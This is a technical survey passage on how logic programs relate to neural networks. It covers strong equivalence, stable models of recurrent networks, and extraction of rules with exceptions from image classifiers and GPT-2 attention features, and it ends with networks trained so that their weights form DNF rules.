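Two programs are strongly equivalent if they have the same stable models no matter which rules we add to both. Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde proved in 2001 that strong equivalence is the same as equivalence in the logic of here-and-there. An interpretation in this logic is a pair ⟨Y, X⟩ of sets of atoms, where Y is a subset of X. The atoms in Y are true "here" and those in X are true "there". We can therefore check strong equivalence in this logic without trying every possible addition.

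For ordinary rules, the SE-models described in *Strong Equivalence Made Easy* give a simple way to check strong equivalence. A set of atoms satisfies a rule if the head is true whenever the body is. The pair ⟨Y, X⟩ is an SE-model of a program if X satisfies the program and Y satisfies its reduct for X. Two programs are strongly equivalent when they have the same SE-models.

The pair ⟨∅, {p}⟩ shows that the two programs for the output that is always on are not strongly equivalent. The set {p} satisfies both programs. The reduct of the longer program is p ← p, which ∅ satisfies because p is false in ∅. The reduct of the shorter program is p ←, which ∅ does not satisfy.

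According to *Strong Equivalence for LPMLN Programs* (2019), replacing the law of excluded middle, "F or not F", with a weaker principle turns the deduction rules of classical logic into those of here-and-there. α-reduction relies on excluded middle, since it concludes h from the fact that h follows from both q and ¬q. Deleting a subsumed rule doesn't use this law, because if h ← a is present, h ← a, ¬b adds nothing even in here-and-there. We can therefore delete the second rule without affecting any stable model.

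Neither kind of equivalence implies the other:

| First program | Second program | One-step equivalent | Strongly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ← p and p ← ¬p | p ← | yes | no |
| p ← p | no rules | no | yes |
| a ← and c ← a | a ← and c ← | no | yes |
| p ← | p ← ¬q | no | no |

In the second row, deleting p ← p never changes a stable model, but it removes the network's one-bit memory. The third row shows the pair of programs discussed earlier, which reach the same final state at different speeds.

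Definite programs with the same one-step operator are strongly equivalent. *Characterization of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs in Intermediate Logics* shows that programs without negation are strongly equivalent exactly when they are equivalent in classical logic. An interpretation I satisfies all the rules of P exactly when T_P(I) ⊆ I, so programs with the same one-step operator are satisfied by the same interpretations. The shortest definite program for a monotone network can therefore replace any other definite program for it, even inside a larger program.

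Fixed points are easier to preserve than stable models when negation is present. Adding rules R to a program P only adds the atoms in T_R(I) to those in T_P(I), so one-step equivalent programs keep the same fixed points in any larger program. *Relativized hyperequivalence of logic programs for modular programming* (2009) gives the exact condition, which is slightly weaker. The same interpretations must satisfy both programs, and the one-step operators need to agree only on those interpretations. The two programs in the third row of the table meet this condition.

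### When a recurrent network must settle

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues state that a C-IL2P network built from an "acceptable" program, with each output connected to the matching input, always settles into the same state from every starting input. That state is the program's only stable model.

Acyclic programs are a simple special case. A program is acyclic, as artint.info defines it, if we can number its atoms so that every atom in a rule's body has a lower number than the rule's head. Acceptable programs form a somewhat larger class, in which the literals in a body need lower numbers than the head only up to the first literal that is false in a suitable model of the program.

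An acyclic program settles because each atom's rules use only atoms with lower numbers. Atoms with the lowest number therefore have either no rules or only rules with empty bodies, so they reach their final values after one pass, whatever the starting input was. Atoms with the next number depend only on these, so they are final after the second pass, and so on. In the example program from the insertion algorithm, with the rules A ← B, C, ¬D and A ← E, F and B ←, we can give A the number 2 and all other atoms the number 1. If the network starts with all six inputs on, the first pass gives {A, B}, with A on because E and F were on at the start. The second pass gives {B}, and further passes don't change it.

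None of the three small programs in the earlier table is acyclic, since in each an atom depends on itself, directly or through another atom. The network for a program that is not acyclic may still settle, but its final state need not be a stable model. For example, the network for p ← p and p ← ¬p always reaches {p}, which is not a stable model of that program.

Conversely, a program can have exactly one stable model without its network always reaching it. Gelfond and Lifschitz give this example:

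- p ← q, ¬r
- q ← r, ¬p
- r ← p, ¬q

Every rule body contains a plain atom, so no reduct can derive anything from ∅, and ∅ is the only stable model. A network for these rules stays at ∅ if it starts there, but if it starts from {p}, it moves to {r}, then to {q}, and then back to {p}. Six of the eight possible starting inputs lead into this cycle, and the other two, ∅ and {p, q, r}, lead to the stable model.

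Training can remove the guarantee by strengthening connections that the rules don't use, including some that lead from an atom through the hidden layer and back to itself. A network that always settled before training may afterwards cycle or have several fixed points.

### Answer sets for networks

All these stable models are defined for programs, so a network's stable models depend on which program someone extracts from it. Antić (2024), in *Neural Logic Programs and Neural Nets*, defines them for the network itself and calls them answer sets, the usual name in later work. His networks consist of threshold units that are on or off, and an interpretation lists all the units that are on, including hidden ones.

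To test whether a set of units I is an answer set, we start with J = ∅. A unit is established if its sum reaches its threshold for every set K that contains all of J and nothing outside I. The established units form the next J, and we repeat this until J stops changing. I is an answer set if the final J equals I.

Suppose two units, p and q, each have a threshold of −0.5 and are connected to each other with weights of −1. To test {p}, we consider K = ∅ and K = {p}. The unit q is off in both, so p has a sum of 0, which is above its threshold, and is established. With K = {p}, q has a sum of −1, which is below its threshold, so q is not established. The result is {p}, so {p} is an answer set, and by symmetry so is {q}. These are also the stable models of p ← ¬q and q ← ¬p.

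Because the answer-set test includes hidden units, two networks with the same outputs can have different answer sets. Suppose one network is built from p ← p and p ← ¬p, with a hidden unit A that is on when p is on and a hidden unit B that is on when p is off. The network's only fixed point is {p, A}. When we test this set, K = ∅ leaves p and A without support, and K = {p} switches B off. No unit is established, so the network has no answer set. A second network, built from p ←, has a hidden unit that is always on. That unit is established first and then establishes p, so the network has one answer set. A pedagogical method could not tell the two networks apart because their outputs are identical.

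We could also ignore the hidden units and apply the same test to the function from inputs to outputs. Both networks would then have the answer set {p}, because the output is on for every K. This version of the test gives the stable models of the complete list of prime implicants, because an output stays on for every K between J and I exactly when it has a prime implicant whose plain atoms all belong to J and whose negated atoms all lie outside I. The result no longer depends on how someone shortened the rules, but it ignores the differences in wiring that Antić's version takes into account.

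Antić also proves that every such network is equivalent to a "neural logic program", and that one-step equivalence, which he calls "subsumption equivalence", holds as well. The proof is short because each rule copies a unit with its weights and threshold. The earlier unit h would become one rule with the body a, b, c, d, the weights 2, 2, 2 and −3, and a threshold of 3. The translation is exact, but a reader still has to add up the weights, and extracting ordinary rules would still require something like subset search.

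Antić assumes that a unit, once active, stays active or that the network remembers that it was. This assumption makes no difference in a network without negative weights that starts from ∅, since no unit ever switches off. With negative weights, it can lead to the wrong state. The units p and q, which inhibit each other, both switch on in the first pass. If they then stay on, the network remains at {p, q}, although only {p} and {q} are answer sets. Antić's definition identifies the states that the wiring can justify, but the network may never reach any of them. The definition also applies only to units that are on or off, and he leaves the real-valued units needed for backpropagation to future work.

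## Rules with exceptions from image classifiers and language models

Negation as failure causes none of these problems in a program where no atom depends on itself. Such a program can state a general rule once and list its exceptions separately. Researchers have extracted rules with exceptions from image classifiers and have looked for similar rules in a language model.

### Default rules

A default rule holds unless the program can derive a listed exception. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) gives the general form as a label that follows from some conditions and "not exceptions". The usual example is that birds fly unless they are penguins. Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, add an imaginary super-penguin that can fly, which is an exception to the exception. If we also add chicks, which can't fly until they are fledged, the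 program is:

- flies ← bird, ¬abnormal
- abnormal ← penguin, ¬super-penguin
- abnormal ← chick, ¬fledged

Without the atom "abnormal", the rules have to list every way of avoiding both exceptions:

- flies ← bird, ¬penguin, ¬chick
- flies ← bird, ¬penguin, fledged
- flies ← bird, super-penguin, ¬chick
- flies ← bird, super-penguin, fledged

The first version, which uses a default, has six body literals, and the second has twelve. Each further exception with two conditions adds one rule to the first version but doubles the number of rules in the second. With ten such exceptions, the first version has 11 rules with 22 literals, and the second has 1,024 rules with 11,264 literals. Each input can change the answer in only one direction, so the second version is the unique smallest program without an extra atom.

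The extra atom, which functions as a hidden unit, makes the rules shorter. If every exception has only one condition, adding an atom doesn't shorten them. For example, flies ← bird, ¬penguin, ¬ostrich is already as short as it can be.

The extra atom also means that one pass through the rules is no longer enough. If "abnormal" starts as false, the first pass derives that a penguin flies, and the second pass corrects this. "Abnormal" therefore has to be evaluated before "flies". Such an order always exists in a stratified program, where no atom depends on itself through a negation. A stratified program has exactly one stable model, which is the program's answer.

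### Learning a default and then its exceptions

The FOLD algorithms learn such programs from tables of examples. In the early version that *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018) describes, the default part contains only plain atoms, and negation appears only in front of exceptions. Wang and Gupta's FOLD-SE also allows negated atoms in the default part. It works as follows:

1. Start with a rule for the class that has an empty body.
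2. Add the literal that best separates examples of the class from the others, and keep only the examples that satisfy the body.
3. Repeat this until the rule wrongly covers at most half as many examples as it correctly covers.
4. Swap the two groups, so that the wrongly covered examples become the ones to capture. Run the same procedure on them to learn rules for a new atom, ab1, and add ¬ab1 to the body.
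5. Discard the rule if it correctly covers less than 0.5% of the training examples. Otherwise, remove the examples it covers and learn the next rule.

In Wang and Gupta's small example, Tweety and Woody fly, while Polly the penguin and Kitty the cat do not. The literal "bird" covers Tweety and Woody but also wrongly includes Polly. One error is within the limit, so the algorithm keeps the literal and swaps the flying and non-flying examples. It now needs a literal that covers Polly but not Tweety or Woody, and finds "penguin". The resulting rules are `flies ← bird, ¬ab1` and `ab1 ← penguin`.

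The last step removes rules that cover very few cases. On census income data, the earlier FOLD-R++ learned nine rules. Two covered 3,428 and 1,999 test examples, and the other seven each covered at most two. FOLD-SE was equally accurate on the same data with two rules and five literals.

Over 19 data sets, FOLD-SE averaged 4.2 rules and 88% accuracy. FOLD-R++ reached the same accuracy with 18.1 rules, and RIPPER, a well-known rule learner, reached 81% with 23.6. FOLD-SE needs fewer rules partly because it uses a different measure of how well a literal separates the examples. By itself, this measure cut FOLD-R++'s rules by about half but made almost no difference to decision trees, and Wang and Gupta do not know why.

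Short rule sets can also be accurate because one outcome is much more common than the other. For 145,460 days of Australian weather, FOLD-SE averaged 2.5 rules and 82% accuracy. Its precision of 85% and recall of 94% imply that about four days in five were dry, so always predicting "no rain" would have been nearly as accurate. On recordings of brain activity, shortening the rule set from 69 rules to five lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

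### NeSyFOLD

These algorithms learn from tables, so extracting rules from an image classifier requires turning its activations into a table first. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, do this with the last convolutional layer of a network. Each filter in that layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds to each part of the image. The method has four steps:

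1. Run the training images through the trained network. For each image and filter, square the numbers in the feature map, add them up and take the square root. This gives a single number, the norm.
2. For each filter, calculate the mean and standard deviation of its norm over the training images. The cut-off is 0.6 times the mean plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. The filter counts as true for an image if its norm is above the cut-off.
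3. Give the table of true and false values to FOLD-SE-M, a version of FOLD-SE for more than two classes.
4. Use the resulting rules in place of all the later layers.

For a filter with a mean norm of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the cut-off is 6 + 3.5 = 9.5. This formula does not use the network's answer, whereas Odense and d'Avila Garcez chose cut-offs for M-of-N rules by how much information each one gave about that answer.

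At first the rules contain only filter numbers. One example is "class 2 ← ¬3, 54, ¬ab1", where 3 and 54 are filters. To name a filter, Padalkar and colleagues take the ten images with the highest norms from a collection in which people have marked which object each pixel belongs to. They keep the regions where the filter responds, calculate how much of these regions each object fills, and name the filter after the object with the highest score. If other objects score almost as high, their names are added. For example, scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers can give the label "cabinets1 door1". With labels, the rule above might become:

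bathroom ← ¬bed, bathtub, ¬ab1

The two negations have different meanings. ¬bed holds when filter 3 is not above its cut-off, while ¬ab1 holds when no rule derives ab1.

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on photographs of rooms and roads and on German traffic signs. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, a method that makes each class depend on a few strongly responding filters, and extracted rules again. In this table, "size" is the total number of literals in the rule bodies:

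| Images | Network accuracy | Rules: fidelity | Rules: accuracy | Rules: size | Retrained: fidelity | Retrained: accuracy | Retrained: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 93% | 92% | 28 | 93% | 92% | 12 |
| The same and kitchen | 94% | 85% | 84% | 49 | 87% | 86% | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 94% | 92% | 26 | 92% | 91% | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 83% | 79% | 60 | 82% | 78% | 23 |
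| Five kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 64% | 131 | 70% | 67% | 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 46% | 42% | 131 | 49% | 44% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 85% | 99 |

With two or three classes, the rules match the network fairly closely. With ten kinds of room, they disagree with it on more than half of the images, so they are of little use for describing it. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the cut-offs, because converting each filter's output to true or false loses information and more classes need more filters. For the ten rooms, they learned the rules from only the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident.

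The retrained networks gave much smaller rule sets with similar or better fidelity. But as with Bern2Edge, the rules describe a network modified to be easier to describe. The traffic-sign results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

An earlier system, ERIC, extracts rules from the same kind of network with a method similar to decision trees. Its rule sets had 211 literals on average, while NeSyFOLD's had 120 without retraining. The numbers of different filters were much closer, at 71 for ERIC and 63 for NeSyFOLD, which suggests that NeSyFOLD's rules are shorter mainly because of how they combine the filters. The comparison is inexact because ERIC's code is not public and its figures come from earlier papers with a similar set-up.

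### A filter below its cut-off

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates NeSyFOLD with a rule for bedrooms, which requires the model to find a bed and a pillow but no sink. A filter for sinks can stay below its cut-off even when the image contains a sink, because the cut-off applies to the norm of the filter's output, which may be low if the sink takes up little of the image.

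The norm combines the strength of a response with its area, so it can make a predicate true or false incorrectly. Suppose a filter responds to bathtubs, its feature map has 14 × 14 cells, and the cut-off for the norm is 5. In one image, a small bathtub in the background gives a strong response of 3 in two cells and 0 elsewhere. The norm is √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2, so "bathtub" is false even though the image contains one. Another image has no bathtub, but its tiled wall gives a weak response of 0.5 in all 196 cells. The norm is √(196 × 0.25) = 7, so "bathtub" is true.

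The cut-off also depends on the training images. If we add many images with large bathtubs, the filter's mean norm rises. An image that used to count as containing a bathtub may then no longer count, even though neither the image nor the filter has changed.

Labels that name several objects make negation harder to interpret. If a filter responds to cabinets or doors, the atom "cabinets1 door1" is true when at least one of them is probably visible. Its negation would have to mean that neither is visible. Each name added to a label makes the negation harder to satisfy, because one more object must be absent.

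Padalkar and colleagues checked the labels by hand, but only for filters that were true in a rule that had correctly classified a test image. They counted a label as correct if any of its objects was visible in the region where the filter responded. As expected, longer labels were correct more often. They did not check how often a filter labelled "bed" was false for an image containing a bed, and one would need to know that to trust ¬bed.

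¬bed is still a correct description of the classifier. The literal holds when filter 3 is at or below its cut-off, and the rules use it in that sense, but reading it as a statement about the room would be a mistake.

### Vision transformers

Filters suit this method because each one responds to a local pattern. A vision transformer has no such filters. It divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them, so information about a single object may be spread over many units. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore add a layer designed for rules. Their system, NeSyViT, replaces the network's final classification layer with 128 units whose activations lie between 0 and 1, and trains the network with three aims:

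- Images of the same class should produce similar activations, and images of different classes should produce different ones.
- Each activation should be close to 0 or 1, so that a cut-off at 0.5 loses little information.
- Most activations should be close to 0.

FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the 128 true or false values, and these rules classify the images. On the same data as before, the results were:

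| Images | Ordinary transformer | NeSyViT | Rules | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| The same and kitchen | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| Five kinds of room | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| Ten kinds of room | 76% | 94% | 10 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 51 |

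On average, NeSyViT is 5.1 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary transformer. Padalkar and Gupta contrast this with an average loss of 10.1 points for NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp. However, they seem to have subtracted the network's accuracy from the fidelity of NeSyFOLD's rules instead of from the rules' accuracy. With the accuracy figures in the earlier table, the average loss is 12.3 points.

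The gain may come from the extra training that groups images by class, rather than from the rules. The ordinary transformer did not receive this training, and Padalkar and Gupta do not test it with an ordinary final layer. They also do not report fidelity, because the rules are part of the classifier and there is no separate final layer to compare them with.

The very short rules also leave most of the computation inside the network. The 43 rules use about 44 different units for 43 traffic signs, or roughly one unit per class. A rule such as "this is a stop sign if the stop-sign unit is on" is accurate but doesn't explain how the network recognises a stop sign.

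Some of the negation is hidden in the order of the rules. For the three rooms, they are:

1. bedroom ← bed
2. bathroom ← ¬appliances
3. kitchen ← refrigerator

("Appliances" stands for a unit that the labelling method named after a water cooler, a tray, a refrigerator and a range.) The classifier tries the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that fires. Padalkar and Gupta admit that the second rule looks odd by itself, since a bedroom has no kitchen appliances either. If we want rules that work in any order, we have to write out what the earlier rules have already excluded:

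- bedroom ← bed
- bathroom ← ¬bed, ¬appliances
- kitchen ← ¬bed, appliances, refrigerator

This doubles the number of literals from three to six. The same step would give a list of 43 one-literal rules as many as 946 literals. The sizes in both tables are therefore smaller than they would be for a program as defined earlier, where the order of the rules doesn't matter.

The second rule classifies an image as a bathroom without any evidence of a bathroom. If both units stay off for a photograph of a street, the rules classify it as a bathroom. This conclusion depends on every image showing one of the three rooms. The labels are also less reliable than those for filters. Padalkar and Gupta found that one of the three units consistently responded to beds, while the other two responded to mixtures of things.

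### Rules for attention in a language model

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. When it processes a token, its attention heads combine information from that token and the earlier ones. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules that describe what these heads do. They describe features rather than single units, and obtain these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large collection.

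People usually work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. These texts are unlikely to reveal an exception, because an exception keeps the feature inactive. For example, a feature that responds to all web addresses except Twitter's will look like a feature for all web addresses.

The strength of an output feature depends on two kinds of score. A value score indicates how much an earlier token raises or lowers the output feature. An attention score indicates how strongly the current token draws on an earlier one. The head turns the attention scores into shares that add up to 1:

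share of token i = exp(attention score of i) / sum of exp(attention score) over all tokens

strength of the output feature = sum over all tokens of share × value score

Friedman and colleagues distinguish three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", promotes the output when one token follows another, with any text in between.
- An absence rule, such as "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English", suppresses it.
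- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than something else.

A small example shows how one head can produce all three. Suppose "Vancouver" has a value score of 1 for "English", and the attention score of "Montreal" gives it twice the share of "Vancouver". We ignore all other tokens. In head A, "Montreal" has a value score of −1, and the output is on if its strength is above 0. In head B, "Montreal" has a value score of 0, and the output is on if its strength is above 0.5.

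| Before "speaks" | Share of "Vancouver" | Share of "Montreal" | Strength in A | Strength in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 100% | – | 1 | 1 | on |
| Vancouver, Montreal | 33% | 67% | −0.33 | 0.33 | off |
| Vancouver twice, Montreal | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | off |
| Vancouver three times, Montreal | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | on |

The first two rows fit the default rule English ← Vancouver, speaks, ¬Montreal. The last row does not, because enough mentions of "Vancouver" outweigh "Montreal". The exact rule for both heads is that "Vancouver" must occur more than twice as often as "Montreal".

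The two heads always give the same output, but for different reasons. In head A, "Montreal" counts against "English". In head B, "Montreal" affects "English" only by taking attention away from "Vancouver", and any other word with the same attention score would do the same. A rule containing ¬Montreal doesn't show which is happening.

### Extracting attention rules from GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its input has 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million possible pairs of an earlier and a current feature. For each output feature, they reduced this number as follows:

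1. Take the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these, take the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs by the product of their two scores, or by how much small changes to a pair's attention score affect the output feature on some training texts.
4. Turn the best pairs into skip-gram rules and join them with "or".

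In the first layer, each input corresponds to one token, so the rules can be written with actual words. A single rule, "If … then", describes one feature well. Another feature responds to several contexts related to cars and needs a longer list of rules. Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, but that results are poorer in higher layers. Ranking by effect on the output finds more of the cases where a feature is active, but also produces more false alarms.

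These rules contain no negation, and the test is unlikely to reveal that it is missing. For each feature, the test uses the texts that activate the feature most and randomly chosen texts that do not activate it. An exception matters only when a text matches a skip-gram rule but does not activate the feature, and random texts seldom match the rule. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore favours recall over precision.

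They therefore searched for absence rules separately. For each output feature, they took its strongest pair and looked for a distractor, meaning another earlier feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. Their figures for how often they found one differ:

| Part of the paper | Share with a distractor |
|---|---|
| Abstract | over a quarter of features, in the first layer |
| Introduction | over a third of skip-gram features, in the first layer |
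| Results | a majority of skip-gram features |

These could all be correct if they refer to different groups of features, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It does state that distractors become more common in higher layers.

The search shows only that at least one of the 24,576 features is a suppressing feature. If nine features have higher attention scores than the one in the rule, and each is equally likely to have a positive or a negative value score, the chance that at least one qualifies as a distractor is 511/512. Some distractors may never appear in the same text as the pattern they would suppress. But the search could also miss absence rules, because it considers only one pair per output feature.

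Two further tests support the claim that distractors matter. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor, and the output feature is weaker in those texts on average. In a test on the first layer, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a distractor to the beginning of texts, and the feature became weaker with each copy. But any added word takes some attention from the others, since the attention shares add up to 1. They do not mention a comparison with neutral words, which would show how much of the decline is due to the distractor itself.

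### The Twitter example

One feature in the first layer responds to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address, but the presence of "twitter" suppresses it. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", and the attention scores are 0.079 and 0.097, respectively.

The value score of "twitter" is so close to 0 that this case resembles head B more than head A. Suppose that both input features are equally active and that "twitter" takes half of the attention that "://" would otherwise receive. The strength then falls from 0.119 to 0.056, and it would still fall to about 0.06 if the value score of "twitter" were exactly 0. Whatever share of the attention "twitter" takes, about 94% of the decline comes from the lost attention and the other 6% from the negative value score.

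If these were the only two tokens, "twitter" would need 17 times as much attention as "://" to bring the strength below 0. Friedman and colleagues show a Twitter address that does not activate the feature, so other tokens or a threshold in the feature probably help keep it inactive.

In the first layer, ¬twitter is easier to check than ¬bed, because we can see whether the word occurs in the text. But the head doesn't separately test whether "twitter" is missing. If the head attends to another word instead, the feature may be suppressed even though ¬twitter holds, and if "://" occurs often enough, the feature may be active even though ¬twitter is false. In higher layers, the rules refer to features instead of words, and an inactive feature, like a filter below its cut-off, doesn't show that the concept it is named after is missing from the text.

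Counting rules are harder to find, and Friedman and colleagues give only a few examples. In one, a first-layer feature tends to be stronger when "games" occurs several times. Their extraction method assumes that a single earlier feature is responsible for the output, so it can't describe a head that spreads its attention over many tokens.

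## Networks trained so that their weights are rules

Bern2Edge and NeSyViT both change a network before describing it, because the weights of an ordinary network seldom translate into short rules. Other researchers go further and restrict training so that each unit corresponds to a logical "and" or "or". The rules can then be read directly from the weights, and they agree with the trained network by construction. But that network may be less accurate than one trained without the restrictions.

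### Units that act as "and" or "or"

Every propositional formula has a disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of several "and"s, such as "(a and not b) or c". For one output, this is a program in which each "and" is a rule body. *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks* (2019) builds such formulas from special "and" and "or" units, with a weight for each input that indicates whether it belongs to the formula. Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, get both kinds from an ordinary unit by fixing its bias. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, the output is tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β), and the bias is

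β = δ · (max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|).

Training sets the weights, and the bias is calculated from them. The unit acts as "and" when δ = 1 and as "or" when δ = −1. A positive weight stands for a plain atom, a negative weight for a negated one, and a weight of zero leaves the atom out.

For example, the body a, ¬b, c can have weights 6, −6 and 6. The bias for "and" is 6 − 18 = −12. If all three literals hold, the total is 18 − 12 = 6, and the output is almost exactly 1. If one fails, it contributes −6 instead of 6, so the total falls to −6 and the output to almost −1. The bias for "or" is 12, so the total is −6 if no literal holds and 6 if one does.

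Values of δ between 1 and −1 give M-of-N rules. *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (2026) proves this for units that output exactly 1 or −1. With five inputs, each with a weight of 1, the arithmetic is:

| δ | Bias | The unit is on when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | all 5 inputs are on |
| 1/2 | −2 | at least 4 are on |
| 0 | 0 | at least 3 are on |
| −1/2 | 2 | at least 2 are on |
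| −1 | 4 | at least 1 is on |

Cingillioglu and Russo start training with δ near 0 and gradually move it to 1 or −1. A strict "and" over many inputs is hard to train from the start, because correcting one input does not change the output while others are still wrong.

### Pruning and thresholding

After training, the weights differ in size. To turn them into a program, Cingillioglu and Russo proceed as follows:

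1. Set each weight to zero in turn, and keep it there if performance hardly drops.
2. Choose a cut-off. Set smaller weights to zero and all others to 6 or −6, depending on their sign.
3. Prune again, in case the second step has enlarged a weight that should be zero.

A hidden "and" unit with weights 6, 0, 0 and −6 becomes the rule c ← a₁, ¬a₄. An output unit with weights 0, −6 and 6 becomes the two rules d ← ¬c₂ and d ← c₃.

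In the first test, the network classified graphs by whether they contained one of several hidden patterns, which took rules of 7 to 51 literals on average. Without flipped training inputs, thresholding lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. With 15% of the inputs flipped at random, thresholding raised accuracy on the easiest version from 89.5% to 100%, probably by removing weights that had fitted the noise. With 30% flipped on the hardest version, it lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 74.3%.

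The second test used images of shapes, so the network also had to learn what to treat as an atom. These are the median accuracies before and after thresholding, where guessing would score 50%:

| Task | 1,000 examples: before | After | 5,000 examples: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Between | 100% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Occurs | 99% | 79% | 99% | 96% |
| XOccurs | 98% | 51% | 96% | 51% |
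| All four together | 99% | 55% | 99% | 92% |

On XOccurs, the network answers nearly every question correctly, but the rules extracted from it do no better than guessing. Cingillioglu and Russo found that the rules consistently beat guessing only if the network had reached at least 99% accuracy.

### Units that contain several rules

Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, trace part of this loss to "and" units with unequal weights, which can stay on when a literal with a small weight fails. Each failing literal lowers the unit's total by twice the size of its weight, so the unit is on exactly when the weights of all failing literals add up to less than half the largest weight.

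Their example has inputs a₁ to a₅ with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. Half the largest weight is 3. The literals ¬a₁ and ¬a₅ must hold, and at most one of ¬a₂, ¬a₃ and a₄ may fail. In the earlier notation, this is c ← ¬a₁, ¬a₅, 2 of {¬a₂, ¬a₃, a₄}. Thresholding can keep the three small weights or drop them, and both choices are wrong:

| Version | Inputs that switch on c (of 32) | Disagreements with the unit |
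|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 4 | – |
| Small weights kept: c ← ¬a₁, ¬a₂, ¬a₃, a₄, ¬a₅ | 1 | 3 |
| Small weights dropped: c ← ¬a₁, ¬a₅ | 8 | 4 |

Baugh and colleagues write that the first of these programs alters the unit's behaviour "slightly", but it misses three of the four inputs that switch the unit on.

They split such a unit into several rules, one for each maximal set of literals that can all be false while the unit stays active. Each rule omits the literals in its set. In this example, the method gives three rules with four literals each, which together match the unit exactly. The rules are the unit's prime implicants, so the method is effectively another subset search, and its running time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

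They compared both methods by F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases found (1 is perfect):

| Data | Network F1 | Lost by thresholding | Lost by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Budding yeast genes | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Fission yeast genes | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Car ratings | 0.963 | 0.122 | 0.027 |
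| Flower genes | 1.000 | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Monks | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer | 0.718 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mammalian cell genes | 1.000 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Forest cover | 0.859 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Diabetes | 0.882 | 0.031 | 0.021 |

On average, the loss falls from 0.106 to 0.016. (For breast cancer, another table in the paper gives the program 0.765, which is higher than the network's score and doesn't fit a loss of 0.003.)

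Splitting doesn't remove the loss entirely because it works only on the hidden layer. The output layer is still thresholded, although the activations it receives are not exactly 1 or −1. In one example, two hidden units with activations of −0.52 and 0.54 switch an output on, but rounding those activations to −1 and 1 switches it off. C-IL2P networks can have the same problem after training.

Problems with more than two classes need a further change, because several outputs can be active at once. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) adds a fixed last layer with a rule for each class, such as class₁ ← ¬class₂, ¬class₃. Like the earlier pair p ← ¬q and q ← ¬p, these rules have one stable model for each class, but a single pass through the layer may not produce any of them. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no outputs with a probability for each class.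 Baugh and colleagues use this version for the car and forest data, so only the hidden layer becomes ordinary rules in those cases.

### Neural Logic Networks

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* uses weights between −1 and 1 that have a meaning before any rounding. In an "and" unit, a weight of 0.8 means that the input is required with a probability of 80%, and −0.65 means that its absence is required with a probability of 65%. Training can therefore learn a "not" by moving a weight below zero. The unit multiplies one factor for each input:

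- 1 − w(1 − x) if w is positive
- 1 − |w|x if w is negative

Suppose the inputs "ball", "green" and "heavy" have weights of 0.80, −0.65 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, −1 and 0, which is the rule "a ball that is not green":

| Object | Output before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ball, not green | 1 | 1 |
| Light ball, not green | 0.85 | 1 |
| Light green ball | 0.30 | 0 |
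| Light cube, not green | 0.17 | 0 |

Each unit also has a bias, which estimates the effect of conditions missing from the data. A finished rule may therefore come with a probability, such as 90%, of being right in the cases it covers. The network matches ordinary logic only if the inputs are 0 or 1, the weights are −1, 0 or 1, and the biases have no effect.

The method rounds the weights one by one instead of applying one cut-off to all of them. For each weight, it compares the network's error with the weight set to 0 and to 1 or −1, and keeps the value that gives the lower error. This requires running the training data through the network again for every weight. For the census data, with 46,913 parameters and 32,561 people, it could take more than a billion predictions.

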